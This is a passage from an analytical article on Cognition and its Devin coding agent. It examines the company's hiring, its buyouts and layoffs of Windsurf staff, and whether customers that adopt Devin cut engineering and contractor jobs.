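Cognition's hiring fits Wu's view. The company said in May that it was growing its team, and its engineering staff had grown by about 10% in the few months that spring when Devin took over most of the commits. But a company whose revenue is growing by more than 10% a month would probably hire anyway, and Cognition may still need far fewer engineers than it would without Devin. Its run rate of almost $900 million in September, with about 340 employees, is roughly $2.6 million per person.

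Cognition treated Windsurf's staff more harshly. In August 2025, three weeks after announcing the purchase, it cut 30 people from the Windsurf team and offered buyouts to the roughly 200 others, according to The Information's *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. Those who left would get nine months' salary. Shibu (2025), writing for Entrepreneur, reports that those who stayed had to accept 80-hour weeks. ITC.ua quotes Wu's email to them, "We don’t believe in work-life balance," and reports that they had until 10 August to decide.

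Wu presented the offer as a test of whether people suited Cognition's culture, not a way to save money, according to TBPN Digest's *Cognition integrates Windsurf acquisition with performance-first culture offer* (2025). This is fairly believable because the buyouts were expensive, as departing staff also received all their shares immediately instead of over four years. Wu also told Stripe that Windsurf was attractive partly because its sales and other non-engineering teams were intact, and Cognition was behind in those areas. His explanation accounts for the buyouts better than the 30 layoffs.

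No account of these cuts connects them to Devin, so they are poor evidence that the agent replaced anyone. They show that Cognition wanted fewer people working longer hours. If other software companies copied that approach, they would need fewer engineers even without AI, because 100 people working 80 hours a week put in as many hours as 200 people working 40.

### What customers do with the time they save

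Wu controls hiring at Cognition, but not at its customers. If Devin saves a bank 10,000 hours of engineering, the bank may use the time to build more, as he hopes, or it may cut costs. Cognition advertises both new products and savings, including a 30% fall in Citi's spending on technology vendors.

Cuts like these can move job losses from one company to another. A bank that stops using a contractor may keep all its own engineers, or even hire some, while the contractor lays people off. According to Crane and Soto's figures, about a third of American programmers work in computer systems design and related services, an industry made up largely of contractors. Its employment grew by more than 3% a year before the pandemic and has shrunk by about 1.25% a year since ChatGPT's release. The end of the pandemic boom could explain much of the decline, and there is no evidence that Devin caused it.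 But a study of only the companies using an agent would miss job losses at their contractors, especially if the contractors' engineers work abroad.

The best evidence would be figures from Devin's large customers showing how many engineers they employed, how many contractors they paid and how many graduates they hired in the two years before and after they adopted Devin. Comparing those figures with those of similar companies that adopted agents later would show whether customers were building more with the same people or doing the same work with fewer. Graduate hiring and contractor numbers matter most, because a company can reduce both without announcing layoffs.
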